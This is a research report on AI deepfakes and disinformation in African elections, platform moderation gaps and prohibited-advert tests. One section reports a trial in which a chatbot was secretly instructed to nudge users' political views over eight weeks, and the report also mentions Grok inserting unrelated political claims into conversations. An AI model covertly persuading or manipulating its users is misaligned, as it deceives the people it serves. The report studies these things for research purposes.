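Researchers can track how a falsehood spreads without questioning voters, but they need surveys or experiments to find out whether it changed beliefs or votes. Few of these studies come from Africa. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* (Bowles, Croke and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which more than 80% of misinformation studies dealt with countries in the Global North.

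### Surveys of trust

Van Damme and colleagues judged AI's effect on South Africa's 2024 election partly by trust in news, which fell from 61% in 2022 to 57%. They may be right that AI caused no notable decline, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Every South African lived through the same campaign, so there is no unexposed group to show what trust would have been without the fakes. The 57% also comes from an annual Reuters Institute survey whose interviews take place early in the year, before the Trump and Biden videos circulated.

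Fakes could lower or raise trust. Some people may start to doubt everything they see, while others go back to the newspapers and broadcasters they know. If both happened, average trust would hardly change.

According to Afrobarometer figures quoted by Finlay and colleagues, 57% of people across 39 countries had little or no trust in their national electoral body, including 76% in Nigeria, 64% in South Africa, 58% in Senegal and 53% in Kenya. The interviews took place from 2021 to 2023, so the South African and Senegalese figures can't reflect those countries' 2024 election campaigns. Distrust was already widespread when AI fakes appeared. South Africans' general pessimism also predates generative AI. In all, 83% told Afrobarometer that the country was heading in the wrong direction, up from 46% in 2011.

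Surveys of awareness give conflicting results. Most South Africans in the 2023 Ipsos poll agreed that AI makes realistic fake news easier to produce, which Van Damme and colleagues count as resilience. Hive Mind reports that the security firm KnowBe4 surveyed 800 adults in five African countries, including South Africa, in the same year and found that about half had never heard of deepfakes. The questions differ, and people can easily agree with a statement about AI that an interviewer has just read out. KnowBe4 sells security training, so it benefits from finding that people are unprepared.

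Finlay and colleagues studied 40 media students in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal in more depth, using questionnaires and group discussions. They chose media students to see how much credulity remains among people with education, internet access and some training in judging sources. Students in later years of study were more careful about what they shared, but many would still forward an election fake if it was funny or concerned the safety of family or friends. Belief in false claims was highest among the Nigerians, and higher among men than women.

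With only 40 people, such comparisons are unreliable. About 40% of the male students believed that the photographs of the moon landing were faked, which is about eight men if half the students were male. The Senegalese students trusted their electoral body more than the Kenyan students trusted theirs, but in Afrobarometer's national samples, Senegalese adults were slightly more distrustful than Kenyan adults. The sessions help explain why people forward things, but they can't show whether a fake changed a belief, because the researchers did not compare students who had seen a particular fake with students who had not.

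### Experiments in African countries

Experiments can make that comparison. They often report effects in standard deviations (SD) so that readers can compare results from questions with different scales. An effect of 0.1 SD would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

The most direct African test of a political deepfake was a survey experiment in Kenya with 7,000 respondents. They watched an AI-generated clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme, with viewers' comments displayed alongside it. Support for the politician fell when the comments did not mention that the clip was synthetic. Sceptical comments restored only part of the lost support.

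This experiment is good evidence that a deepfake can damage an African politician, at least for the duration of a survey. It is more relevant to the Ghanaian recordings, in which a candidate incriminates himself, than to Eminem's endorsement of the EFF, because an accusation gives voters a reason to withdraw support, while a rapper's opinion may give them no reason to change their vote. The experiment also ensured that participants watched the clip. In a real campaign, many of the politician's supporters would never see it, and those who did might hear his denial the same day.

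Wack and Parry (2025) studied a different use of AI in a South African survey experiment, *Synthetic Diversity*. They tested whether a party could win support from another ethnic group by inventing a spokesperson who appears to belong to it. They modelled the experiment on the tactics of a secessionist movement and varied the ethnicity of the AI-generated presenter in a political advert. Fact-checkers might miss such an advert because its arguments need not be false. Another Kenyan project, *Russian Disinformation in Kenya*, has a registered plan for an experiment with about 5,000 urban Kenyans aged 18 to 40, but it does not study AI. Its test messages concern genetically modified crops and recruitment into the Russian military.

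The trial closest to an actual African campaign restricted people's WhatsApp use instead of showing them fake content. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) enrolled 820 people in South Africa, 678 in India and 928 in Brazil, of whom 742, 653 and 825 stayed to the end. For the four weeks before each country's 2024 vote, one group limited its time on WhatsApp and another switched off automatic downloads and avoided photos, videos and audio. A control group changed its behaviour for only three days. The researchers checked compliance with screenshots. The abstract gives the time limit as ten minutes a day, but their slides give five.

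At the end, participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had come across each one and whether they believed it. People who had cut back had seen fewer of both the false and the true stories, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Their views on policy and their feelings about parties, leaders and ethnic groups did not change. They reported feeling happier and less anxious.

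This is the best evidence on whether a month of election rumours on WhatsApp, including any made with AI, changes political attitudes. It suggests that any short-term effect is not large, but it can't rule out a small one. If the researchers split the 742 South Africans equally into three groups, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.25 SD, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Pooling the three countries lowers the detectable effect to roughly 0.15 SD. Participants could also still hear rumours from friends who kept using WhatsApp.

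An earlier trial during Brazil's 2022 election, described by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, also found less exposure to false rumours and no change in beliefs. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Those who joined, by contrast, moved towards the party running their group and became better at telling true news from false.

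The results are compatible, because a party's group delivers one side's messages every day, while cutting down on WhatsApp removes messages from all sides, whose effects may cancel out. If so, the danger to an election depends less on the total amount of false content than on who controls the groups people join.

### Six months of fact-checks by WhatsApp

Bowles and colleagues instead tested the effect of giving people corrections. They enrolled 8,947 South African Facebook users between October 2020 and September 2021. Participants were on average 28 years old and mostly urban. Africa Check sent most of them three fact-checks every two weeks for six months over WhatsApp, either as a short text or as one of three versions of a podcast, while a control group received none. Most of those who received fact-checks could also earn money by answering monthly quizzes about them. About half of the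 participants, 4,543, completed the final survey.

| Outcome after six months, for people with paid quizzes | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about recent fact-checks | +0.41 SD |
| Scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories | +0.11 SD |
| Knowledge of how to verify a claim | +0.10 SD |
| Telling new true stories from new false ones | +0.06 SD |
| Trust in social media | −0.08 SD |
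| Favourable views of the government | +0.06 SD |
| Use of social media for news; checking claims | No significant change |

The last positive effect in the table, 0.06 SD, matters most for elections. Many of the fact-checks refuted exaggerated claims of government corruption or incompetence, and people who received them came to see the government slightly more favourably. This suggests that the ordinary flow of falsehoods had been slightly reducing support for the governing party. However, the measure combines ratings of the government's performance, trust in information from officials and intention to vote for the party in power, so the effect can't be converted into a number of votes. The corrections might also have improved the government's image among people who had never heard the original falsehoods.

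Bowles and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measures are self-reported. Participants who received the fact-checks without a paid quiz on them learned much less, and fact-checkers can't normally pay their readers. People clicked only about 11% of the links in the text messages. The trial ended before ChatGPT came out, and its fact-checks dealt with conventional falsehoods. It supports the general claim that false content can affect political attitudes, and gives a sense of how small the effect is when researchers spend six months trying to reverse it.

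### Trials of AI persuasion elsewhere

No African trial of AI persuasion appears to have been published. The most realistic trial so far is American. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

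Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (confidence interval 0 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as a ballot measure. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

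Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. When few of them had encountered the topic after five weeks, they added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. If the campaign affected only the 60% who did, the effect on them was about 0.057 SD, only about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

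A company could make its chatbot push a view more openly, but users would notice. In May 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and the episode became public.

The 21-point shift is a warning that AI can sway people who listen to it, but the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, which also directed people to discuss the topic, the effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD within three weeks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour as well as opinion.

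*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, a cheaper tool that campaigns already have. In an experiment with 5,267 people, covering immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, the videos' effect was 0.001 percentage points larger. Newer models may well be more persuasive.

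Chatbots could have a larger or smaller effect on African voters than these results suggest. People with few independent news sources might find a fluent chatbot more convincing than Americans with many sources do. But fewer than half of Nigerian adults regularly get news online, long chats use up mobile data, and few models argue as well in Hausa or isiZulu as in English. Paid study participants also finish conversations that busy people would abandon.

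The more important difference is that the AI in the open conversation responded to each person's objections over several turns. The accounts that investigators caught in Rwanda, Ghana and Kenya mostly posted slogans and short comments, and they are not known to have argued with voters one at a time. Their posts were more like the passing remarks that barely moved opinions than the conversation that moved them by 21 points. The American trials give more reason to worry about an operation that answered voters individually on WhatsApp in their own language than about the networks found so far.

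### Comparing the last polls with the result

Another way to look for an effect on votes is to compare the final opinion polls with the official result. A fake released in the last days, such as the Ghanaian recordings, can't have influenced people polled before its release. An analyst averages the final polls and checks whether the result differs from that average by more than the usual polling error.

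The method can detect only large effects. In a poll of 1,500 people, a party with 40% support has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points from sampling alone. Averaging five such polls reduces it to about 1.1 points, but does not reduce errors the polls share, such as missing people without phones or guessing wrongly who will turn out. A fake that moved 0.2% of voters would be too small to detect. A detectable late swing could equally have come from a debate, a price rise or a party's efforts to get its supporters to the polls.

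South Africa had more polls than most African countries, but even there it is hard to use them to detect a fake's effect on the vote. The MK Party won 14.6%, which was 0.2 points above its best independent poll and 6.2 points above its worst, so the polls differed by far more than any fake could plausibly have moved the vote. Polls taken after the Trump video spread in early March also already included whatever effect it had, so they would match the result even if the video had changed votes.

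Comparing polls with results is less informative in other countries. Several polls before Nigeria's 2023 election put Peter Obi first, but he finished third in the official count. His supporters blamed rigging and others blamed the polls, in which many people refused to name a candidate, but neither explanation depends on AI. Senegal bans the publication of polls during the campaign, and a poll in Rwanda would mean little because nearly every vote goes to the president.

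Pollsters could learn more before Nigeria's next election by interviewing the same people twice and asking whether they had heard particular recordings. They should also ask about a recording that never existed, because some people claim to remember anything they are asked about. This would measure exposure better than view counts do, but it would not fully correct for the fact that people who dislike a candidate are more likely to hear recordings that damage him.

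### How many votes could the Trump video have moved?

Even without good polls, it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit on the effect of one fake. The fake Trump endorsement of the MK Party is the obvious choice because DW, citing Allen and Nehring, calls it the most-shared AI item of the campaign. This estimate assumes 50,000 views, in line with the tens of thousands that Allen and Nehring report for three copies on X. South Africa had 27.8 million registered voters and a turnout of 58.64%, or about 16.3 million votes.

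Suppose also that every view came from a different person, that all of them voted, and that 5% switched to the MK Party because of the video. The video would then have changed 2,500 votes, or 0.015% of the total. The table shows the results for a range of switching rates, and for the 150,000 views on Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla's post. The 1% and 21% rates are the American results for hidden and open AI persuasion. Those results measured opinions on a policy, so they are only reference points here.

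| Viewers who switch | Votes from 50,000 views | Share of all votes | Votes from 150,000 views | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.003% | 1,500 | 0.009% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.015% | 7,500 | 0.05% |
| 21% | 10,500 | 0.06% | 31,500 | 0.19% |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.31% | 150,000 | 0.92% |

A seat in the 400-member National Assembly took about 40,000 votes. Even with 150,000 views, the video would have moved fewer votes than that at every rate except the last, which is impossible. The ANC missed a majority by about ten percentage points, or 1.6 million votes, so it would have lost its majority without the video even if all 150,000 viewers had switched from the party because of it.

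For these viewers the estimate is generous, because it counts repeat views, plays abroad and MK Party supporters who had no vote to switch.

The calculation leaves out the copies on TikTok and any in private groups. For the video to move one percentage point of the vote, about 163,000 people would have had to switch. If 5% of viewers switched, some 3.3 million voters, or about one in eight of those registered, would need to have seen it. A clip could reach that many South Africans if it spread through family groups across the country, but nothing suggests that this one did.

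The estimate also covers only one video and only switched votes. Several fakes aimed at the same candidate could have a larger combined effect, although the same politically active people would probably see most of them. A video could also add votes by bringing out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home. The estimate also excludes damage to trust, a candidate's withdrawal, and violence after a false claim of rigging.

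### Claims that AI decided African outcomes

Several published works nevertheless say or imply that AI has already swayed African elections. Okolo makes the strongest claim, describing suspected and confirmed cases of AI propaganda "influencing electoral outcomes or precipitating coups" in countries including Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Senegal. The propaganda items existed, but Okolo presents no polling, turnout or voting data to show these effects.

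In two of the three cases, the AI content cannot have caused the event because it appeared afterwards: the Burkinabè avatar clips followed the September 2022 coup, and the Senegalese video followed the election. Okolo is more careful about Niger, where she finds too little evidence to say what part AI played in the disinformation after the 2023 coup.

In Nigeria, the forged recording of Atiku Abubakar came out before the vote. He lost to Tinubu by about 1.8 million votes, so the recording would have decided the election only if it made some 900,000 Atiku voters switch to Tinubu in less than a day. That is more than a tenth of his supporters, and the estimate at the time was that thousands of people had heard the recording. If the voters had switched to Obi or stayed at home instead, about 1.8 million would have had to do so. The recording may not have involved AI.

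Claims of this kind can lose their qualifiers when repeated. An article on the news site iAfrica names the same countries as Okolo, plus Gabon and South Africa, and says evidence shows that AI propaganda is already influencing electoral outcomes. It gives no data and omits the word "suspected". Readers who see the claim in both places might mistake it for two separate findings.

Allen and Nehring write that the impact of AI disinformation in many African countries was underestimated in 2024. They also say that empirical knowledge of its impact remains scarce, which makes the size of any underestimate hard to judge. DW writes that studies show AI content is increasingly influential in Africa, but its South African example is based on how widely people shared the Trump video. Allen and Nehring's study of Mauritius makes the boldest causal claim, that the government's false denial decided the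 election. This is improbable because the government lost by 35 points.

The title of the Institute for Security Studies commentary, *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, makes a claim that is plausible but unproven, and harder to test. Ibrahim Traoré has not faced an election, so there are no votes to compare. Fakes that glorify him could still discourage protest or reassure soldiers, but many of the posts come from outside Burkina Faso, and people living under a junta may not tell an interviewer what they think of its leader.

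The claim that AI had little effect also needs testing. Van Damme and colleagues concluded that AI disinformation did not seem to have had a significant impact on South Africa's election, because they found so few examples. This is a reasonable inference about the national result, since a few fakes would each have needed an audience of millions to change it. They also suggest that public awareness, internet freedom and a free press made South Africa resilient. Those factors may have helped, but the fakes were also crude and the parties had cheaper ways to reach voters. Testing the explanation would require running the same experiment in several countries with different media systems, for example by repeating the Kenyan deepfake study in South Africa and Rwanda.

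## How platform safeguards worked in African countries and languages

Platform safeguards may also help explain why AI fakes had little visible effect in South Africa, but their record was poor. In 2024, Meta (owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), TikTok, Google (owner of YouTube) and X all had rules against deceptive AI content, and most made extra promises for South Africa's election. Platforms labelled or removed some of the best-known fakes, but they also approved almost every prohibited advert that campaigners submitted as a test, in both English and African languages.

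### What the companies promised

TikTok made the most specific promises. In April 2024, it told South Africans that it banned misleading manipulated content, including AI content that showed a public figure endorsing a political view, and required creators to label realistic AI content (TikTok, 2024). It did not accept paid political advertising. Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation, would check claims for it in several South African languages.

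TikTok also said that 99% of the content it removed for election and civic misinformation in late 2023 came down before anyone reported it. The figure covers only content TikTok removed, so it could still have been 99% if TikTok had missed nine false videos for every one it caught.

Meta promised a South African operations centre, tools to show who was behind political adverts, and fact-checks by Africa Check and AFP, according to *Framework Agreement* by Dass, Hendricks and Robertson, who write for the Legal Resources Centre (LRC), a South African public interest law firm. When a fact-checking partner rates a post as false, Meta adds a warning label and shows the post to fewer people. It removes only what it considers the most serious misinformation.

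Meta's partners checked content in English, Afrikaans, isiZulu, Sesotho and Setswana, and TikTok named the same five languages for its in-app Election Centre. Neither list includes isiXhosa, the home language of about one in six South Africans, though TikTok offered some educational videos in it.

Labels for AI content were new. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic synthetic videos in March 2024, and Meta started labelling AI content more widely in May, the last month of South Africa's campaign. X's rules allowed it to label or remove deceptive synthetic media, and it also relied on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from reading messages, so it can't make similar promises and limits forwarding instead. After several forwards, a message is labelled as forwarded many times, and users can send it to only one chat at a time.

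In February 2024, Google, Meta, TikTok, X and 16 other technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to develop ways of marking and detecting such content and to respond when it appeared on their services. The accord covered only convincing audio, video and images that faked candidates, election officials and other important election figures, or that misled people about how to vote. This definition excluded cheapfakes and the AI-written posts in Rwanda and Ghana, and may also have excluded the crude Eminem video.

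South Africa's electoral commission had its own Framework of Cooperation with Google, Meta, TikTok and Media Monitoring Africa, the organisation behind the Real411 complaints site. The commission had worked with platforms in the two previous general elections, but the Press Council's *Electoral Commission partners with social media giants to combat disinformation* describes this as the first formal framework. The companies agreed to remove deceitful content and incitement, add warnings, help with voter education and cooperate through Real411.

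Dass and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the framework: X did not sign it, and it was not legally binding. Meta, TikTok and Google also refused to share detailed election plans with civil society groups and argued that local laws did not bind them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mozilla (2024) reviewed more than 200 election measures that platforms had announced in 27 countries over seven years and found them formulaic and ineffective.

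### From upload to label or removal

The first checks on a new post don't depend much on language. Software compares the file with material the platform has already removed, which can catch copies of a known deepfake. It may also look for hidden data that some AI tools attach to their output. That data often disappears when someone takes a screenshot, records the screen or sends the file through another app. Without it, an AI label depends largely on the uploader, and someone trying to deceive voters has no reason to add one.

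Next, AI programs called classifiers estimate how likely the post is to break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. The platform can automatically remove posts with very high scores, send those with middling scores to human reviewers and leave the rest online. For a video in Hausa, it needs software that turns Hausa speech into text and a classifier that works in Hausa. If either makes a mistake, the video may get a low score and never reach a Hausa-speaking reviewer, so hiring more reviewers would not solve this problem on its own.

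Companies often use multilingual models for languages with little training data. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, explains that such models apply patterns learned from languages like English to these low-resource languages. Much of the text available in them comes from poor translations, religious works or Wikipedia, which don't resemble arguments on Facebook. Kenyans also mix Swahili with English and with Sheng, an urban slang that changes so fast that a model can be out of date within months.

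Human reviewers, many of whom work for outsourcing firms, then apply the platform's rules to the posts in their queue. A user's report can send them a post that the classifier missed, but they still have to understand it. Fact-checkers work separately and usually more slowly. Meta exempts politicians' posts from fact-checkers' ratings in any language.

Platforms review adverts before anyone sees them, so researchers can test the review process without exposing the public to harmful material.

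### Tests with prohibited adverts

The campaign group Global Witness and its partners have tested how platforms review adverts in several countries. They submit adverts that clearly break a platform's rules, schedule them for a future date, record whether the platform approves them and delete them before they run.

In 2022, during Ethiopia's civil war, researchers submitted 12 Amharic adverts to Facebook, some of which amounted to calls for genocide. Global Witness' *‘Now is the time to kill’* reports that Facebook approved all of them. Meta replied that Facebook should not have approved them. A week later the researchers submitted two more Amharic adverts, and Facebook approved them within hours.

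All 12 texts came from real Facebook posts that people had already reported, seven of which were no longer online. Software might have caught some of the adverts by comparing them with removed posts, without understanding Amharic. The test included no English adverts, so it can't show whether Facebook would have done better in English.

A test in Kenya weeks before the August 2022 election compared English and Swahili, using 20 adverts that called for killings and rape, among other things. Facebook approved 17 without flagging them, according to Nation Africa's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. Facebook initially rejected the other three, all in English, but for profanity and bad grammar. It approved them after the researchers corrected the grammar and removed the swear words but left the hate speech in.

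WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech*, an Associated Press report, includes Meta's reply that it had dedicated teams of Swahili speakers and technology to find harmful content. Meta said it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya in six months, but it did not publish an estimate of how much it had missed, so the number is weak evidence of its success. According to *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022), by Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that had worked on the test, Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote afterward that the pressure had helped Meta's teams improve their AI systems.

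In 2023, Global Witness and the LRC submitted xenophobic adverts to Facebook, TikTok and YouTube in South Africa, ten each in English and Afrikaans and nine each in isiXhosa and isiZulu (Global Witness, *We need to kill them*, 2023). The platforms approved all of them except one advert that Facebook rejected in English and Afrikaans but approved in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

In August the researchers submitted ten adverts that threatened and dehumanised women journalists, each in all four languages, and tested X as well. Global Witness reports that Meta and TikTok approved all 40 within a day. YouTube also approved all 40, but limited the audience for 21. X halted two English adverts after the researchers had run further tests, and approved the rest.

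The LRC ran its own test shortly before the May 2024 election, using 16 short video adverts containing election disinformation. YouTube and TikTok each rejected one. Deenik, who worked on the project at the LRC, writes that both platforms accepted false information about voting, including a wrong election date. The LRC's accounts of the test don't give the language of each video. TikTok's approvals are harder to excuse because it has a policy against paid political adverts, which these would probably have broken even if they had been accurate.

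| Test | Platform | Languages | Adverts submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Facebook | Amharic | 14 | 14 |
| Kenya, 2022 | Facebook | English, Swahili | 20 | 20 (3 after edits) |
| South Africa, June 2023 | Facebook | English, Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu | 38 | 36 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | TikTok | Same four | 38 | 38 |
| South Africa, June 2023 | YouTube | Same four | 38 | 38 |
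| South Africa, August 2023 | Meta | Same four | 40 | 40 |
| South Africa, August 2023 | TikTok | Same four | 40 | 40 |
| South Africa, August 2023 | YouTube | Same four | 40 | 40 (21 limited) |
| South Africa, August 2023 | X | Same four | 40 | 38 |
| South Africa, May 2024 | TikTok | Not given | 16 | 15 |
| South Africa, May 2024 | YouTube | Not given | 16 | 15 |

Meta responded to each test from 2022 and 2023 in much the same way, saying that "both machines and people make mistakes" and that it can review an advert again after it goes live. The second point is fair, since the researchers deleted their adverts before any later review. But the possibility of a later review is not very reassuring if the first review approves nearly everything.

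Facebook isn't necessarily worse at catching ordinary posts than adverts. Global Witness argues that it must be, because Meta says it holds adverts to a stricter standard, but users can report ordinary posts, and Meta may use different software for the two. The tests are also only indirect evidence about AI fakes, because they concerned hate speech and voting falsehoods. There seems to be no published test in which researchers submitted deepfakes in an African country.

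Dass and colleagues conclude that Meta did not fully keep its promises for the 2024 election. They may be right, but they tested only YouTube and TikTok in 2024, and their Facebook results are from 2023.

### How much language explains

The two 2023 tests in South Africa allow a rough comparison of languages. Together, the platforms stopped three of the 70 submissions in English and one of the 204 in Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Two of the three English rejections came from X after extra testing. Protection was therefore slightly better in English, but the platforms still approved about 96% of the English adverts, so poor coverage of African languages can't be the main reason adverts got through.

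TikTok's reply to the August test also points to a different cause. It said its software had correctly flagged the adverts but a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. It added that its moderators speak English, Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu. If that account is accurate, the failure came from the moderator's training, workload or judgement.

Platforms can screen election adverts much better than they did in South Africa. In 2024 Global Witness tested false election adverts in the United Kingdom, and TikTok and YouTube either rejected them all or suspended the accounts that submitted them. Earlier that year, the same two platforms had approved 15 of 16 adverts in the LRC's South African test. The comparison is imperfect because the adverts differed and the companies may have learned to recognise Global Witness's method. Still, such a large gap suggests that the companies put more effort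 into some countries than others. YouTube also approved every false election advert in a test before India's 2024 vote.

Differences in law may be part of the reason. Global Witness notes that approving the British adverts could have broken UK law. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, while South Africa's framework contains no penalties.

### Moderation in Swahili, North African Arabic and Hausa

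Language matters more in everyday moderation. Elswah, a researcher at the American digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), surveyed 143 frequent social media users in Kenya and Tanzania and interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates. Meta applies the same policies to all Swahili speakers and also has its Swahili moderators review English content from outside Africa. TikTok adapts some enforcement to East African cultures, but the Nairobi firms that moderate Swahili content hire only Kenyans.

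Kenyan moderators can misread Swahili posts from Tanzania. "Shoga", for example, can mean a friend in Tanzania but more often means a gay man in Kenya, so a moderator could mistake an affectionate comment for abuse or miss a real insult. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids much of this confusion by hiring moderators from each Swahili-speaking country to review posts from that country.

Of the 107 people in Elswah's survey who had reported content, 46% said the platform acted, 28% said it did nothing and 25% did not know. One Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated a relative. After a month, she emailed a contact at Meta, and the account disappeared within two hours. The quick removal suggests that the account clearly broke the rules and that the normal reporting system had failed. The survey is small and has no comparable group of English speakers,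 who also complain about ignored reports, so it can't show how much worse the service is in Swahili.

CDT found similar problems in North Africa. According to Elswah, moderators there handle content from across the Arab world and often don't understand the dialects of the Maghreb, the region that includes Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) also covers unexplained removals and "shadowbanning", in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. CDT (2025) compared Swahili and Maghrebi Arabic with Tamil and Quechua. All four have too little training data for accurate AI moderation.

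Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic-speaking moderator at TikTok's Kenyan hub, had to judge videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages he did not understand. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, reports that, by his own account, he usually left a video up if it looked harmless and nobody had reported it, and removed it if many people had. Under that rule, an organised group could get a rival's video removed by reporting it often enough, and a false voice-over on harmless pictures could stay online.

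TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025 and 592,000 in the second, mostly with automated systems. These figures don't show how many removals were correct. One Kenyan who posts mostly about politics in Swahili temporarily lost his account and never learned why. The Christian Science Monitor first reported his story, and TikTok would not tell the newspaper which African languages its AI tools cover.

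Chamisa also writes that more than 98% of African languages are essentially invisible to moderation systems. This overstates the evidence, which comes from a study of general language models, not the platforms' own tools. He founded a company that builds video moderation software for African languages, so he benefits if people think existing tools are inadequate. TikTok's secrecy makes it impossible to check the real coverage.

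For Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria, there is better research on detection software than on what platforms do. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages including Hausa, reports that platforms in the Global South sometimes don't moderate at all and sometimes remove harmless posts because they contain a keyword. Native speakers labelled the data, which could help developers build better classifiers. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, examined whether humans could realistically review everything a model flagged, which depends on cost as well as accuracy.

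Nobody seems to have run an advert test in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo like those in South Africa. Such a test would be among the most useful things researchers could do before Nigeria's election, and it should include English adverts and deepfakes. Results could come quickly, since Meta and TikTok approved the August 2023 adverts within a day.

### What happened to the AI fakes

Platforms acted on most of the famous South African fakes, but their treatment of later copies was inconsistent.

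| Item | What happened |
|---|---|
| Eminem endorses the EFF | TikTok removed it; Instagram put a false-information warning on a copy |
| Biden threatens sanctions | It disappeared from TikTok; copies survived on other platforms |
| Trump endorses the MK Party | X put a "manipulated media" label on the most prominent copy |
| Cape Town pothole image | The artist labelled the original as AI; a Facebook copy had no label |
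| Ghana's Bawumia and Mahama recordings | No reported action |
| 171 pro-Bawumia accounts | X had acted against four when Rest of World published its article |

The Eminem clip clearly broke TikTok's rule against AI endorsements, and TikTok enforced the rule. Instagram's warning came from a fact-check, not from AI-detection software. DFRLab reports that the Biden clip was eventually deleted from TikTok but doesn't say who deleted it, so it may have been the uploader. Nobody has published how many views the Trump video gained on X before the label appeared.

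All three of those videos were in English and had attracted journalists' attention, so these successes do not show how platforms treated fakes in African languages. No platform is reported to have labelled or removed the isiZulu recording attributed to Bheki Mtolo, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case and AI may not have been involved.

Platforms also received complaints from Real411. William Bird, the director of Media Monitoring Africa, said that Meta and TikTok acted when alerted to disinformation but "X has done nothing", according to News24 journalist Hussain (2024). X, which drew most of the complaints, had stayed outside the agreement. X did label the Trump video, so Bird's remark doesn't cover everything it did, but the remark is good evidence of how X responded to complaints.

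The framework may have contributed little to the difference between X and the others, because a company already willing to cooperate would be more likely to sign. DFRLab also found that Community Notes on X could be misleading or arrive after a false claim had spread.

Neither better language tools nor stricter enforcement would have helped WhatsApp catch the Ghanaian recording of Mahama. It was probably in English, but it spread through encrypted messages, which the company could not scan.

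### Fact-checking and moderation in late 2026

Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes. In September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). No African country is among them, so Meta's African fact-checking partners appear safe for now. But Meta hopes the notes will become its standard method and has not given a timeline.

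Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that Community Notes often rely on professional fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

Notes could work even less well in Nigeria. The system normally publishes a note only when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. This stops one party's supporters from voting down the truth, but it requires many active users on each side who can read the post. If a false claim about a Christian candidate is posted in Hausa, a note on it might get plenty of Muslim raters but few Christian ones, and so appear only after the vote or not at all. The Oversight Board has also warned about using notes in politically polarised countries and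 during tense elections.

Human moderation has shrunk too. In November 2022, three months before Nigeria's last presidential vote, Twitter (now X) dismissed almost all the staff at its only African office, in Accra. The Institute for Security Studies writes that Meta, YouTube and X have each scaled back their moderation teams in favour of crowdsourcing. Neither the companies nor the institute give figures for reviewers by African language, so it is unclear how much of the reduction affected African users. Researchers outside the Global North are also poorly placed to find out. Bird told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that researchers in the Global North have better access to platform data because of European laws and links with American universities.

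TechCentral reports that, as of South Africa's 2026 local elections, the country's rules on election broadcasting still applied to radio and television stations but not to X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. The electoral commission's chairman, Mosotho Moepya, warned of a "flurry of deepfakes" and of falsehoods aimed at individual wards. A fake about one ward might be seen by only a few hundred people, so fact-checkers are less likely to hear of it.

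### Preparations for Nigeria's 2027 election

Nigeria votes on 16 January 2027. Its electoral commission, INEC, has placed its new AI unit in its information technology department, according to allAfrica. INEC can identify a fake and publish a correction, but it needs a platform's cooperation to get the fake labelled or removed.

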